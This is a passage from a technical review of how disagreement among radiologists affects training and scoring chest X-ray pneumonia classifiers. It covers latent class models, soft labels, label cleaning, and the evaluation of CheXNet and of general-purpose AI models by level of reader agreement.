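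Raykar and colleagues, who worked on software for detecting cancer, replaced the single prevalence π with a classifier's output for each image and retrained the classifier on the new μ values in every round. An image that looks like a clear case then starts with a higher probability of disease than one that looks normal. In a simulation with two expert and three novice readers, this classifier outperformed one trained on majority votes. Raykar and colleagues warn that the alternating procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, and suggest running it from several starting points.

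### Where the method breaks down

Two readers are too few for the basic version. Their yes-or-no answers give four counts (both yes, both no and two kinds of split), and so three independent proportions, but the method has to estimate five numbers: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Many different sets of values therefore fit equally well. Three readers give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them but not to check the assumptions. With one reading per image, as Khetan and colleagues note, the method estimates that every reader is perfect, because its starting guess is the reader's own answer.

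Fytas and colleagues tried the method on their Cambridge X-rays, which had two readers and three possible answers. Its kappa against the labels a senior radiologist had settled was 0.60 for consolidation and 0.23 for atelectasis. When they instead counted an image as positive if either reader did, kappa was about 0.90 for both. That rule did well partly because the senior radiologist evidently tended to side with whichever reader had reported a finding. A related method that also estimates reader reliability did as well as the rule, so the failure doesn't extend to every model of this kind.

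Shared errors are harder to detect. If three readers miss the same faint pneumonias, as the CT comparisons suggest they often will, their matching answers inflate the method's estimate of their accuracy. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, under 504 combinations of settings. A model that assumed independent errors typically overstated the sensitivity of those two tests by 0.09, and in some settings by 0.4. The standard checks identified the right pair only 10–12% of the time and pointed to the two unrelated tests at least half the time.

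Researchers can add terms for shared errors to a latent class model. In Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, these terms helped substantially when the researchers knew which tests were related, but fitting often failed when they didn't and the pattern was complex. The errors of radiologists reading the same X-ray could all be related. Even so, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* finds that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

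The method assumes that every image has a single true answer. Suppose that all readers have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, that the prevalence is 20%, and that 60% of readers say yes to a particular image. μ is 0.50 with five readers, 0.80 with ten and 0.98 with twenty. As more readers are added, μ approaches 1, which implies that the image is positive and that the 40% who said no were mistaken. If the readers are split because the haze is borderline, that certainty is false. If they are split because some reserve "pneumonia" for dense consolidation and others don't, the method will tend to treat the more common definition as correct and the other as error.

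Some newer versions loosen these assumptions. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, let images differ in difficulty. *BayesPath* (2026), in which an AI model reads each pathology slide several times, uses the share of votes for each answer instead of the count, so that repeated readings don't create false certainty. But according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), it is unclear whether the data can determine a unique solution when a model includes both item difficulty and annotator ability.

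### Networks with an error table for each reader

A neural network can learn the error tables while it trains. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, built one that first estimates the probability of each true label and then passes it through a reader's table to predict what that reader would say. If the network gives an image a 0.7 probability of pneumonia, the predicted chance that reader B says yes is

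0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

The loss compares this prediction with B's actual answer, and training adjusts the network and the tables together. For a new image, the developer uses the network's estimate without the tables.

The loss alone can't separate a reader's errors from the true label. A network that output 0.435, paired with a table in which B makes no errors, would predict B's answers just as well. Tanno and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the correct-answer rates in all the tables, which pushes those rates as low as the data allow. They prove that this recovers the true tables if the network reproduces every reader's answers exactly and the readers are, on average, right more often than wrong in a specific sense. The proof also requires that the network be able to find the true label of every image. When an X-ray is too unclear for that, the penalty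 will tend to count the image's ambiguity as reader error.

Unlike the basic Dawid-Skene method, such a network can work with one reading per image, because it compares each reader's labels with other readers' labels on similar images. Khetan and colleagues alternate between training a network, estimating each reader's table from disagreements with the network's predictions, and retraining with the revised weights. Their analysis assumes that readers receive images at random. If reader A calls 30% of an intensive care batch positive and reader B calls 10% of an outpatient batch positive, this method can't readily separate a lower threshold in A from sicker patients.

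A reader's errors probably also vary with the image, and some networks allow for this. *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images* (2020), which deals with outlining structures, estimates a separate table for each reader at every pixel. But if the tables can take any values, the network can fit the readers' answers perfectly without learning anything useful about the truth, as *Learning from Multiple Annotator Noisy Labels via Sample-wise Label Fusion* (2022) explains.

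### A vote share is not the probability of disease

A classifier that has learned *q* perfectly can predict how likely a reader is to call pneumonia, but this can differ greatly from the chance that the patient has it. Suppose every reader correctly judges from an X-ray that the chance of pneumonia is 40%. The vote share is 1 if they all call pneumonia at 30% suspicion, and 0 if they all wait for 50%. Neither is close to 0.4. A vote share depends on which readers are in the pool and where they set their thresholds, and it includes any errors they share.

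Calibration has the same problem. Cheng and colleagues call a classifier calibrated when its probabilities match the labellers' answers. To calibrate one to disease, a developer would need CT scans or expert diagnoses for a representative group of patients. The Dawid-Skene model doesn't remove this need, because its "true label" is the hidden category that best explains the pattern of agreement, and that category will reflect any bias the readers share.

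Few collections include anything better than readers' labels, and *q* is still worth knowing. Developers can check a predicted *q* by asking more readers, but they need more information about the patient to check a predicted probability of pneumonia. *q* also shows how likely the next reader is to disagree, which a majority label leaves out.

The raw votes on one image give a rough estimate of *q*. When *q* is 0.6, three readers will be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), which makes the image look clear-cut. A classifier trained on many vote shares pools similar images, so its output may be a better estimate of how divided readers would be than the three votes are. The output doesn't show whether readers would disagree about a faint shadow or about the meaning of "pneumonia", but an output near one half marks an image whose single yes-or-no label would depend largely on who read it.

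## Training experiments: majority labels, individual readings, soft labels and corrected labels

In theory, a classifier trained on majority labels ranks images as well as one trained on single readings or vote shares but gives more extreme probabilities. A direct test would train one classifier on vote shares and another on majority labels from the same readings of the same chest X-rays, then compare their accuracy and calibration. A search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment. The closest experiments changed more than the labels, and most measured only accuracy.

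### Individual readings or the final label

Mwaniki, Kamanu and colleagues came closest to this test in *Using Machine Learning Methods Incorporating Individual Reader Annotations*. They used the PERCH X-rays, on which arbitrators had settled the first readers' disagreements. They set aside the images of 802 of the 4,008 children for testing and trained networks on the rest to classify X-rays into the same five conclusions the PERCH readers used.

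One version of each network trained on the final label. The other trained on individual readings and received the reader's identity. This second version converted the image and the reader's identity into two lists of numbers and multiplied them entry by entry, so a feature of the image could count for more with one reader than with another. Both versions trained on each image once per pass through the training set. For a new image, the second version predicted how each of the 18 readers would classify it and averaged the predictions.

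| Network | Accuracy, final label | Accuracy, individual readings | Mean AUC, final label | Mean AUC, individual readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59% | 61% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| ResNet34 | 57% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ResNet50 | 59% | 60% | 0.84 | 0.86 |

A gain of two percentage points on about 800 test images is about 16 more correct answers, which could partly be luck. All three networks improved, but they were tested on the same images, so this is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be. For comparison, labeling every image normal would be correct for about 40% of the whole collection.

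The scoring probably worked against the individual readings, because the reference was the final label, which the second version never saw in training. The arbitrators settled every dispute but supplied only 4 of the 18 averaged predictions. Mwaniki and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each reader instead. On the other hand, averaging many predictions tends to cancel random errors even when the readers don't really differ. The study did not include an average of several networks trained on the final label, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this effect.

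The best network's accuracy was 71% in Bangladesh, 70% in Kenya, 67% in the Gambia, 65% in Thailand, 59% in Mali, 53% in South Africa and 45% in Zambia. Part of this range comes from the mix of patients. The network classified 80% of normal images correctly and, by implication, about 48% of the others. Only 31% of the Zambian images and 28% of the South African ones were normal, compared with about half elsewhere. If the network had been equally good on each type of image everywhere, its accuracy would have been about 57% in South Africa and 58% in Zambia, where the actual result was 13 points lower. The Zambian images were scanned films, but so were those from one of the two Bangladeshi sites.

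The network's accuracy was also lower for children under one year (58%) than for older children (68%). The first two readers agreed less about the younger children too, so some of the images counted as network errors are probably disputed ones that another panel would have labelled differently.

The average of the 18 predictions estimates how readers would divide over an image. Mwaniki and colleagues did not compare this estimate with how the readers actually voted, so their study provides no evidence on calibration.

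### Counting a finding by how many readers saw it

Le, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, trained networks on VinDr-CXR to draw labelled boxes around abnormalities. Three readers labelled each training image. The networks were scored against the consensus test labels by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when boxes have the right label and overlap a reference box.

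The simplest version counted every box from every reader as a true finding, even if several readers had boxed the same area. Le and colleagues' version merged overlapping boxes into one and multiplied its loss by a score based on how many readers had boxed that area. They also ran both versions on a subset that the same three radiologists had read, which let them train on each radiologist's boxes separately.

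| Training boxes | Whole training set | Three-radiologist subset |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist's boxes | – | 0.121, 0.124 and 0.132 |
| Every box from every reader | 0.190 | 0.148 |
| Three single-radiologist networks, predictions combined | – | 0.154 |
| Merged boxes, weighted by agreement | 0.200 | 0.158 |

Most of the gain on the subset came from having three readers instead of one. This is consistent with the theoretical advice to spread readings over more images, because the single readers and the group read the same images, so the group's labels took three times as much work. Merging and weighting added about another 0.01. Two networks of a different design improved by about 0.02 on a stricter version of the measure. Le and colleagues changed the boxes and the weights together, so their results don't show which mattered.

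Weighting by agreement is not the same as using a soft label. Suppose one of three readers reports a finding. With the vote share as the label, the loss for an output *p* is

−[⅓ log *p* + ⅔ log(1 − *p*)]

which is lowest at *p* = ⅓. With a weight of ⅓ on a positive label, the loss is −⅓ log *p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1. The weight makes the push towards "present" weaker but doesn't change its direction. Weighting may therefore help a network find the abnormalities that a consensus panel would accept, but its outputs need not match the share of readers who would report them.

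An earlier method for cancer detection, described in *Cancer Detection with Multiple Radiologists via Soft Multiple Instance Logistic Regression* (2014), labeled a suspicious region with the proportion of radiologists who had marked it. It lowered the label further if only one radiologist had marked the region, which treated a lone mark as more likely to be a mistake than its share of the vote implied.

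### Hedged reports as graded labels

Most X-rays have only one reading, but the wording of the report may show how sure the radiologist was. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, used this wording as graded information. They worked with about 340,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and gave each finding a score *u* from −3 (definitely absent) to 3 (definitely present), based on phrases such as "probable" or "cannot be excluded". Their formulas for turning the score into a training label reduce to

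label = 0.5 + 0.2085 × *u*

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training label | −0.125 | 0.083 | 0.292 | 0.5 | 0.709 | 0.917 | 1.125 |

Zhang and colleagues compared their network with nine others on 14 findings, and it had the highest AUC on 13. Its AUC was 0.779 for pneumonia, where the next best was 0.758, and 0.867 for consolidation, where the next best was 0.859. The other networks had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. When the researchers removed parts of their method one at a time, the graded loss made the largest difference to the average AUC, but they give that result only as a chart.

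They set out to train a calibrated classifier but measured only AUC, which depends on the order of the outputs. Their labels are likely to make the outputs overconfident, because a definite report counts as more than 1 or less than 0. Suppose that, for a group of similar images, 90% of reports are certain of pneumonia and 10% are certain that there is none. The average label is

0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × (−0.125) = 1.0

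Training therefore pushes the output for these images to 1, even though one report in ten says the opposite.

The method also assumes that hedging tracks doubt about the finding. The recorded readings in CheXthought, from Sharma and colleagues, allow a rough check. In 22.7% of readings the reader hedged and still agreed with the original hospital report, and in 23.0% the reader was confident and disagreed with it. Since 61% of all readings were hedged, confident readings agreed with the report only slightly more often than hedged ones, about 42% of the time compared with 37%. Pneumonia fitted the expected pattern better than most findings, with 61% of its readings either confident and in agreement or hedged and in disagreement, compared with 54% overall. The hospital report is only one more reading, so this check measures agreement, not correctness.

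Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from a radiologist's full reasoning than from the report. They trained copies of one openly available model that accepts images and text on the same X-rays with different texts, then tested them on 600 X-rays from the NIH and MIMIC-CXR collections. Accuracy was 52.3% after training on readers' spoken explanations, 50.5% after training on hospital reports and 25.0% after training on explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Adding the path of the reader's cursor to the spoken explanations raised accuracy to 62.7%, so knowing where readers looked evidently helped more than having their longer explanations. Accuracy was measured against the collections' own labels, which were derived from reports. Radiologists in the audit by Rafferty and Rajan rejected most of the MIMIC-CXR pneumonia labels they checked, so this is a weak test of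 which model reads pneumonia better.

### Deliberately wrong labels

*Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (*Tomography*, 2023) simulated a common shortcut in which several readers each label part of a dataset and never compare answers. The researchers used X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou, each labelled as normal or pneumonia, and treated the original labels as the readers' consensus. To simulate reader errors, they reversed between 5% and 25% of the labels on 1,000 training images. They changed normal to pneumonia (as an overcautious reader might), pneumonia to normal, or some of each at random. The 624 test images kept their original labels.

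They trained a standard network and a second one with an extra penalty in its loss. They made randomly flipped copies of each training image, and the penalty was larger when the network's outputs for those copies differed more. A network that has memorised a wrong label for an image will often give a different output when the image is flipped, so the penalty discourages memorising.

The standard network's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 and the penalised network's from 0.75 to 0.84. Each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered the standard network's AUC by 0.004 to 0.005. The penalised network's AUC fell significantly only when normal images were labelled as pneumonia, by about 0.004 per percentage point, though the three patterns of error did not differ significantly from one another.

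The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using a separate set of images with correct labels, which a team that had skipped consensus would not have. They also reversed labels without regard to what the image showed, so an obvious pneumonia was as likely to get a wrong label as a faint haze. In practice, readers disagree mostly on unclear images, where the correct answer is in doubt. The study is therefore good evidence that a network can tolerate scattered labeling errors, but weak evidence about disagreement among readers. The researchers warn that a bias common to all the readers would be nearly impossible to correct this way.

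### Choosing which images to read again

Another approach is to correct the labels. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, looked for the order of rereading that would fix the most errors with the fewest readings. They train a classifier on the existing labels and give each image a score:

score = −log(probability the classifier gives the recorded label) − *H*

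The first term is the usual cross-entropy. *H* is the entropy of the classifier's output, −Σ *p* log *p* over all categories, which is large when the classifier spreads its probability widely. Subtracting it moves ambiguous images down the queue, because each will use up several readings when readers disagree about it.

For example, a classifier choosing among ten categories might give the recorded labels of two images a probability of 5% each. On the first image it puts the other 95% on a single category, so the entropy *H* is 0.20 and the score is 3.00 − 0.20 = 2.80. On the second it spreads the 95% evenly over the other nine categories, so *H* is 2.29 and the score is 0.71. The first image is probably mislabelled and goes near the front of the queue, while the second is probably just hard to identify.

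With a yes-or-no label like pneumonia, this separation mostly disappears. If *c* is the probability that the classifier gives to the opposite of the recorded label, the score becomes

*c* × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)]

This rises with *c* whenever *c* is above about 0.22, and so does the cross-entropy on its own, so the images on which the classifier favours the opposite answer stay in the same order with or without *H*. An image with *c* at 0.95 comes before one at 0.55 only because the classifier contradicts its label more strongly. Bernhardt and colleagues found that *H* made less difference on X-rays, suspected that the two-way labels were the reason, and left it out of that experiment.

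For the X-ray experiment, the researchers took 26,684 images from the RSNA pneumonia dataset and treated the RSNA labels as correct. They built a less accurate set of labels from the original NIH ones, which had been derived from radiology reports. The RSNA label was positive for only 367 of the 808 images that the NIH had labelled as pneumonia, and for 556 of the 6,669 with an NIH label of "no finding". It was unclear how to translate an NIH label of consolidation or infiltration without pneumonia, so the researchers used the RSNA label for 90% of those images and reversed it for the other 10%. In the resulting set, 3,352 labels (12.6%) were wrong, including 2,056 missed opacities.

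A computer simulated the new readings, so no radiologist reread the images. An image left the queue once one answer had a majority among the original label and the simulated readings. If the RSNA readers had expressed doubt about an image, the simulation returned "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.33 or 0.66. Otherwise it always repeated the RSNA label. Most RSNA images had a single reader, so the simulation assumes that any other radiologist would have agreed with that reader. Real readers would disagree more often, and each correction would take more readings.

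Even the simplest classifier needed only about a third as many readings as random order to bring the labels to 90% correct. But 87.4% of the labels were correct at the start, so reaching 90% meant fixing only about 680 of the 3,352 errors. Under the stopping rule, overturning a wrong label takes at least two new readings, and confirming a correct one takes one. Fixing 680 errors would therefore take roughly 6,000 readings in random order and about 2,000 in the classifier's order, a worthwhile reduction that still leaves one label in ten wrong.

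The evidence that corrected labels make a better classifier comes from photographs of everyday objects. Bernhardt and colleagues began with 5,000 photographs, 30% of them mislabelled, and sent about a third of the set for relabelling. A standard network's accuracy rose from 64.1% to between 68.4% and 70.9%, depending on which classifier had chosen the images. With every label correct, accuracy was 73.6%. A rival method, which picks images on which the classifier is unsure of its prediction, raised accuracy to 68.3% but corrected far fewer labels.

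The classifier learns from the labels it later checks. If the extraction software always misreads the same phrase, the classifier can learn the mistake and never flag it. It can also flag correct labels, and in one of the published examples it mistook lung nodules for pneumonia. Even when the method works as intended, it replaces slips and extraction errors first. X-rays that radiologists disagree about come later and get a majority label, which doesn't record the disagreement.

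### Accuracy and calibration compared

*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) compared hard and soft labels outside medicine, in classifiers trained to recognise emotions. Hard (yes-or-no) labels gave the highest F1. Soft labels gave a nearly equal F1 and probabilities much closer to the spread of the annotators' answers. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since F1 depends only on which side of a threshold each output falls. Judging emotions is different from judging opacities, so the differences may not be the same size for chest X-rays.

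*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the spread of answers is the correct training target and that better calibration follows from using it. But *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that studies of soft labels have lacked a basic control, label smoothing. Smoothing moves every label the same distance towards the middle, for example from 1 to 0.95 and from 0 to 0.05. It also reduces overconfidence, and it needs no extra readings. If it calibrates a pneumonia classifier as well as vote shares do, the extra readings aren't needed for calibration. Vote shares should still be better for telling a 3–2 image from a 5–0 one, because smoothing gives both the same label.

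In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and calibration on chest X-rays, but varied the eye-movement data and kept the labels fixed. Eight experts had read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers blacked out the areas a reader had not viewed and used these images for the networks' first round of training. They then tested the networks on a separate collection of 2,897 X-rays with four grades of severity, using the median grade from three or eight other readers as the reference.

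| Eye-tracking used in training | Change in F1 (percentage points) | Calibration error, normal or abnormal | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| One reader | +1.9 (not significant) | 0.116 | 0.096 |
| Three to eight readers | +5.3 to +7.5 | 0.069 to 0.080 | 0.085 to 0.087 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the network's output and the actual share of abnormal images, calculated over groups of images with similar outputs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the output and the label. Lower is better for both. Larger panels improved all three measures, but they also supplied more training images (2,120 to 5,685, compared with about 700 for one reader), so the gain may come from the extra images. The improvement in calibration error and Brier score is also less impressive than it looks, because a network that gave every patient the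 same output, equal to the overall share of abnormal images, would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.087. On one of two outside collections, no panel did significantly better than the network without eye-tracking.

Kittisut and colleagues measured calibration against a single label per image, as most researchers do. That choice can hide the benefit of soft labels or even make it look like a defect. Suppose 80% of radiologists would call pneumonia on an image. A classifier that has perfectly learned vote shares outputs 0.80, and one that has perfectly learned the majority of five readers outputs 0.94. Accuracy treats them alike, since both outputs are above 0.5. The expected squared errors are:

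| Scored against | Output of 0.80 | Output of 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen reader | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| The majority of five readers | 0.075 | 0.055 |

On each kind of label, the classifier trained on that kind scores best, so a developer whose test set had only majority labels would conclude that keeping the disagreement in the training labels had made the probabilities worse. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the usual calibration error is not well defined when annotators genuinely disagree. It recommends also scoring the output against the full distribution of their answers, which requires test images with every reader's answer.

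Sharma and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the image alone, the proportion of readers who would disagree about each finding, and tested it against the readers' actual disagreement on 300 other X-rays from CheXthought. The model predicted an average disagreement of 36.0%, and the observed average was 31.8%. For consolidation, it predicted 34.7% and the observed figure was 32.7%. For pneumonia, it predicted 26.6% and the observed figure was 32.6%, the largest underestimate for any finding.

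These averages don't show whether the model can identify the images readers disagree on, because a model that predicted 32% for every X-ray would match the overall average almost exactly. The observed rates are also hard to reconcile with the kappas from the same project. Pneumothorax had the highest disagreement rate of the nine findings in this test (37.6%), although its kappa was the highest of all 14 findings in the main analysis. A more useful test would compare predicted and observed disagreement for each image, using X-rays with many more than two readers.

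## Scoring experiments: how the choice of reference labels changes a model's result

Most of the training experiments scored each network against a single label per image, so the results depend on who supplied the labels and how much the readers disagreed. The best-known example is a 2017 claim that a neural network outperformed radiologists at detecting pneumonia.

### CheXNet and its four radiologists

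Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) said in *CheXNet* that their network detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on the NIH collection and counted an image as positive if its report-derived labels included pneumonia. Four Stanford radiologists with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, one of them a specialist in chest imaging, independently labelled the 420 test images. They had no information about the patients and did not know how common each finding was.

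The test had no CT scans or outside panel, so the radiologists served as one another's reference. In the November 2017 version of the paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three. They scored CheXNet against the majority vote of each of the four possible groups of three radiologists. CheXNet's AUC was 0.788, and all four radiologists' points lay below its ROC curve.

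The plot also showed the radiologists' average as a fifth point, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to them. If two readers are on the same ROC curve but use different thresholds, their average falls below the curve because the curve bows upwards.

On its project page, the Stanford ML Group, which developed CheXNet, gives a second comparison based on F1. The group scored each set of answers against each of the others and averaged the results. CheXNet's mean F1 was 0.435 (95% interval 0.387 to 0.481), and the radiologists' was 0.387 (0.330 to 0.442). The group reports that the difference was statistically significant, which is possible despite the overlapping intervals because both scores come from the same images.

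F1 is the same whichever of two readers is the reference, because swapping them only swaps precision and sensitivity. Each F1 in this comparison is therefore a measure of agreement between two sets of answers. According to the project page, the group scored every radiologist against "each of the other 4 labels", and one of those four would be CheXNet's. If so, a quarter of the radiologists' average comes from their agreement with CheXNet, and their average agreement with one another, *x*, follows from

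0.387 = ¾*x* + ¼ × 0.435

which gives *x* = 0.371. Gichoya and Borstelmann, in *Will the computer see you now?*, describe the scoring differently, with each radiologist compared only with the other three. In that case *x* is 0.387. Under either description, "above radiologist level" meant that CheXNet agreed with the four radiologists more than they agreed with one another.

A model scored against individual radiologists' labels can outscore the typical radiologist without having more information about the patients. Suppose 80% of radiologists would call pneumonia on an image. Two radiologists picked at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that labels the image positive agrees with a random radiologist 80% of the time. On an image where the split is 60 to 40, the figures are 52% and 60%. A model that always gives the most common answer for each image will therefore outscore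 the typical reader, even on images where most readers are wrong about the disease.

### What the critics said

Gichoya and Borstelmann, both radiologists, summarised a January 2018 discussion of the paper among its authors, radiologists and machine-learning specialists. In the F1 comparison, the radiologist with chest training scored 0.442, slightly above CheXNet. On the earlier ROC plot, the same radiologist's point was below CheXNet's curve. Unless the network also changed between revisions, whether the specialist did better than CheXNet depended on the scoring method. Gichoya and Borstelmann add that the researchers had revised the paper to correct a flaw that counted against the radiologists.

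Much of the criticism concerned the training labels. Luke Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who also audited the NIH labels, reviewed several hundred images and judged about half the labels to be accurate, and only 30–40% of the pneumonia labels. Jeremy Howard, a deep-learning specialist, put the accuracy of the pneumonia labels at 60%. Poor training labels do not invalidate the test, because the four radiologists labelled the test images afresh, but they make it unclear what the network had learned to detect. Oakden-Rayner also asked whether "pneumonia" meant an appearance on the X-ray or a clinical diagnosis, since a patient with a weak immune system can have the disease and a clear X-ray.

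The test conditions also differed from ordinary practice. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that the radiologists had no patient history, earlier X-rays or side views, and cited an estimate that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. They concluded that the test probably understated what radiologists can do. These conditions affected the reference labels too, because the same four radiologists supplied them. With histories and side views, their majority votes might have been different, and so might CheXNet's score.

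Publicity about the network claimed more than the paper did. *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), a Stanford article, described the network as able to diagnose pneumonia better than expert radiologists working alone. According to Practical Patient Care, a trade publication, Oakden-Rayner thought the researchers had been careful to describe the task as detecting pneumonia on X-rays, not diagnosing the disease. He was more critical of a tweet by Andrew Ng, one of the researchers, and of journalists who repeated it.

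The same team later made narrower claims. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2018), Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues found that a successor to CheXNet did better than radiologists on atelectasis but did not differ significantly from them on ten other findings.

### Why a divided panel limits every score

An F1 of 0.387 looks poor for experienced radiologists. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* offers a simple model of why experts can score so low. It treats a reader's answer on each image as the toss of a biased coin. It assumes that another expert matches the panel's majority answer with probability *p*, the share of the panel that gave that answer. So *p* is 0.6 for a 3–2 vote, 0.8 for a 4–1 vote and 1 for a unanimous vote.

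Let *m* be the share of images with a positive majority label. Among *N* images, the expert correctly flags *mNp*, misses *mN*(1 − *p*) and raises (1 − *m*)*N*(1 − *p*) false alarms. Then

expected accuracy = *p*

expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are positive and *p* is 0.9. The expert flags 9 of the 10 positives and 99 of the 990 negatives. Only 9 of the 108 flagged images are positive, so precision is 8% and F1 is 0.15.

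| Chance of matching the majority label | F1, 1% of images positive | F1, 10% positive | F1, 50% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

F1 depends heavily on the share of positive images, as it did for the imaginary classifier in the first section. By this formula, an F1 of 0.387 could come from readers who match the reference 90% of the time when 3.5% of images are positive, or 72% of the time when 12% are positive.

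Expected accuracy does not have this dependence, but disagreement within the panel limits it just as much. If *p* is 0.6 on all of 100 images, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting 80 or more right. If *p* is 0.9, the chance is 99%.

The example with an F1 of 0.15 illustrates the formula more than it predicts radiologists' performance. It assumes that the expert is wrong equally often on positive and negative images, which means a false alarm on one in ten negatives. Real readers rarely raise false alarms on clear images. In CheXpert's test set, all five voters agreed about pneumonia on 394 of the 500 images, and on those images the three radiologists who did not vote gave the same answer 98% of the time. Even so, those three had an average F1 of only 0.27 for pneumonia over the whole set. The formula predicts 0.29 when applied separately to each level of agreement.

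### Scoring by level of agreement

As a remedy, *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* recommends reporting results separately for unanimous and divided images. The researchers tried this on the CheXpert test set with four general-purpose AI models that newer versions have since replaced. They gave each model an X-ray and asked whether the patient had a given condition. The reference was the majority vote of five radiologists, and the comparison group was three others.

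Lung opacity is the clearest example because about 53% of the images were positive at every level of agreement. The last column shows the F1 of a hypothetical labeller who calls every image positive.

| Vote of the five | Images | Three radiologists | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Every image positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 269 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 4–1 | 125 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
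| 3–2 | 106 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| All | 500 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

On unanimous images, the radiologists' F1 was 0.06 higher than GPT-5.1's and 0.17 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On 3–2 images the order reversed, and the weakest model scored higher than the radiologists. This happened because answering "positive" more often raises F1 when half the images are positive and the answers are barely better than chance. The radiologists were still slightly more accurate on these images, at 62% against 58% for GPT-5.1 and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 106 images, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about five points, so none of these differences is reliable.

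No model could have done much better on the 3–2 images. Suppose a model knew exactly what share *q* of all radiologists would say yes to an image. Once the five voters have split 3–2, the probability that "yes" was the winning side is

*q*³(1 − *q*)² / [*q*³(1 − *q*)² + *q*²(1 − *q*)³] = *q*

If *q* is 0.6, the best possible answer matches the majority label 60% of the time, because even a skilled reader cannot tell from the X-ray which radiologists were on the panel.

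Scoring by agreement level exposes weak models. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the radiologists' F1 on the 345 unanimous images was 0.98 and GPT-5.1's was 0.76. On the 50 images with a 3–2 vote, GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher, 0.74 to 0.72. A test set made up of contested images would have made the two look about equally good.

However, the method needs many positive images at each level, and for some findings CheXpert has very few. For an enlarged heart, Google's Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by only 0.02 over the whole set, but by 0.35 on the unanimous images. The researchers present this as a weakness that the overall score had hidden, but only six of the 162 unanimous images (3.7%) were positive. On those 162 images, Gemini 3's accuracy was 91% and the radiologists' was 98%.

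Pneumonia is worse still. The reported percentages imply these counts:

| Vote on pneumonia | Images | Positive by majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 394 | 2 |
| 4–1 | 82 | 1 |
| 3–2 | 24 | 8 |
| All | 500 | 11 |

Eight of the 11 positive labels rest on a single vote. GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.07 over the whole set, compared with the radiologists' 0.27. Its accuracy was 59%, with about 205 wrong answers. At most 11 of those were missed pneumonias, so it must have labelled at least 190 negative images as pneumonia. It clearly failed at the threshold it used, but 11 positives are too few to show whether it can pick out the images that radiologists consider suspicious. It was also asked whether the patient had pneumonia without being told how much suspicion should count as a yes.

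The researchers also propose drawing no conclusions about a model from an overall score below 80%. That rule doesn't work for accuracy on a rare finding, because a labeller who called all 500 images negative for pneumonia would have an accuracy of 98%, higher than the radiologists' 95%.

A more basic problem is that clinicians most need help with the contested images. In CheXpert, the voters disagreed about lung opacity on 231 of 500 images, and nearly all the positive pneumonia labels come from divided votes. A model with excellent results on unanimous images may be of little use to a doctor, who would probably have read those images correctly anyway. Voters who agree can also all miss the same pneumonia, as the CT comparisons suggest, and a model that detected it would be marked wrong on the images whose labels are supposed to be the most trustworthy.

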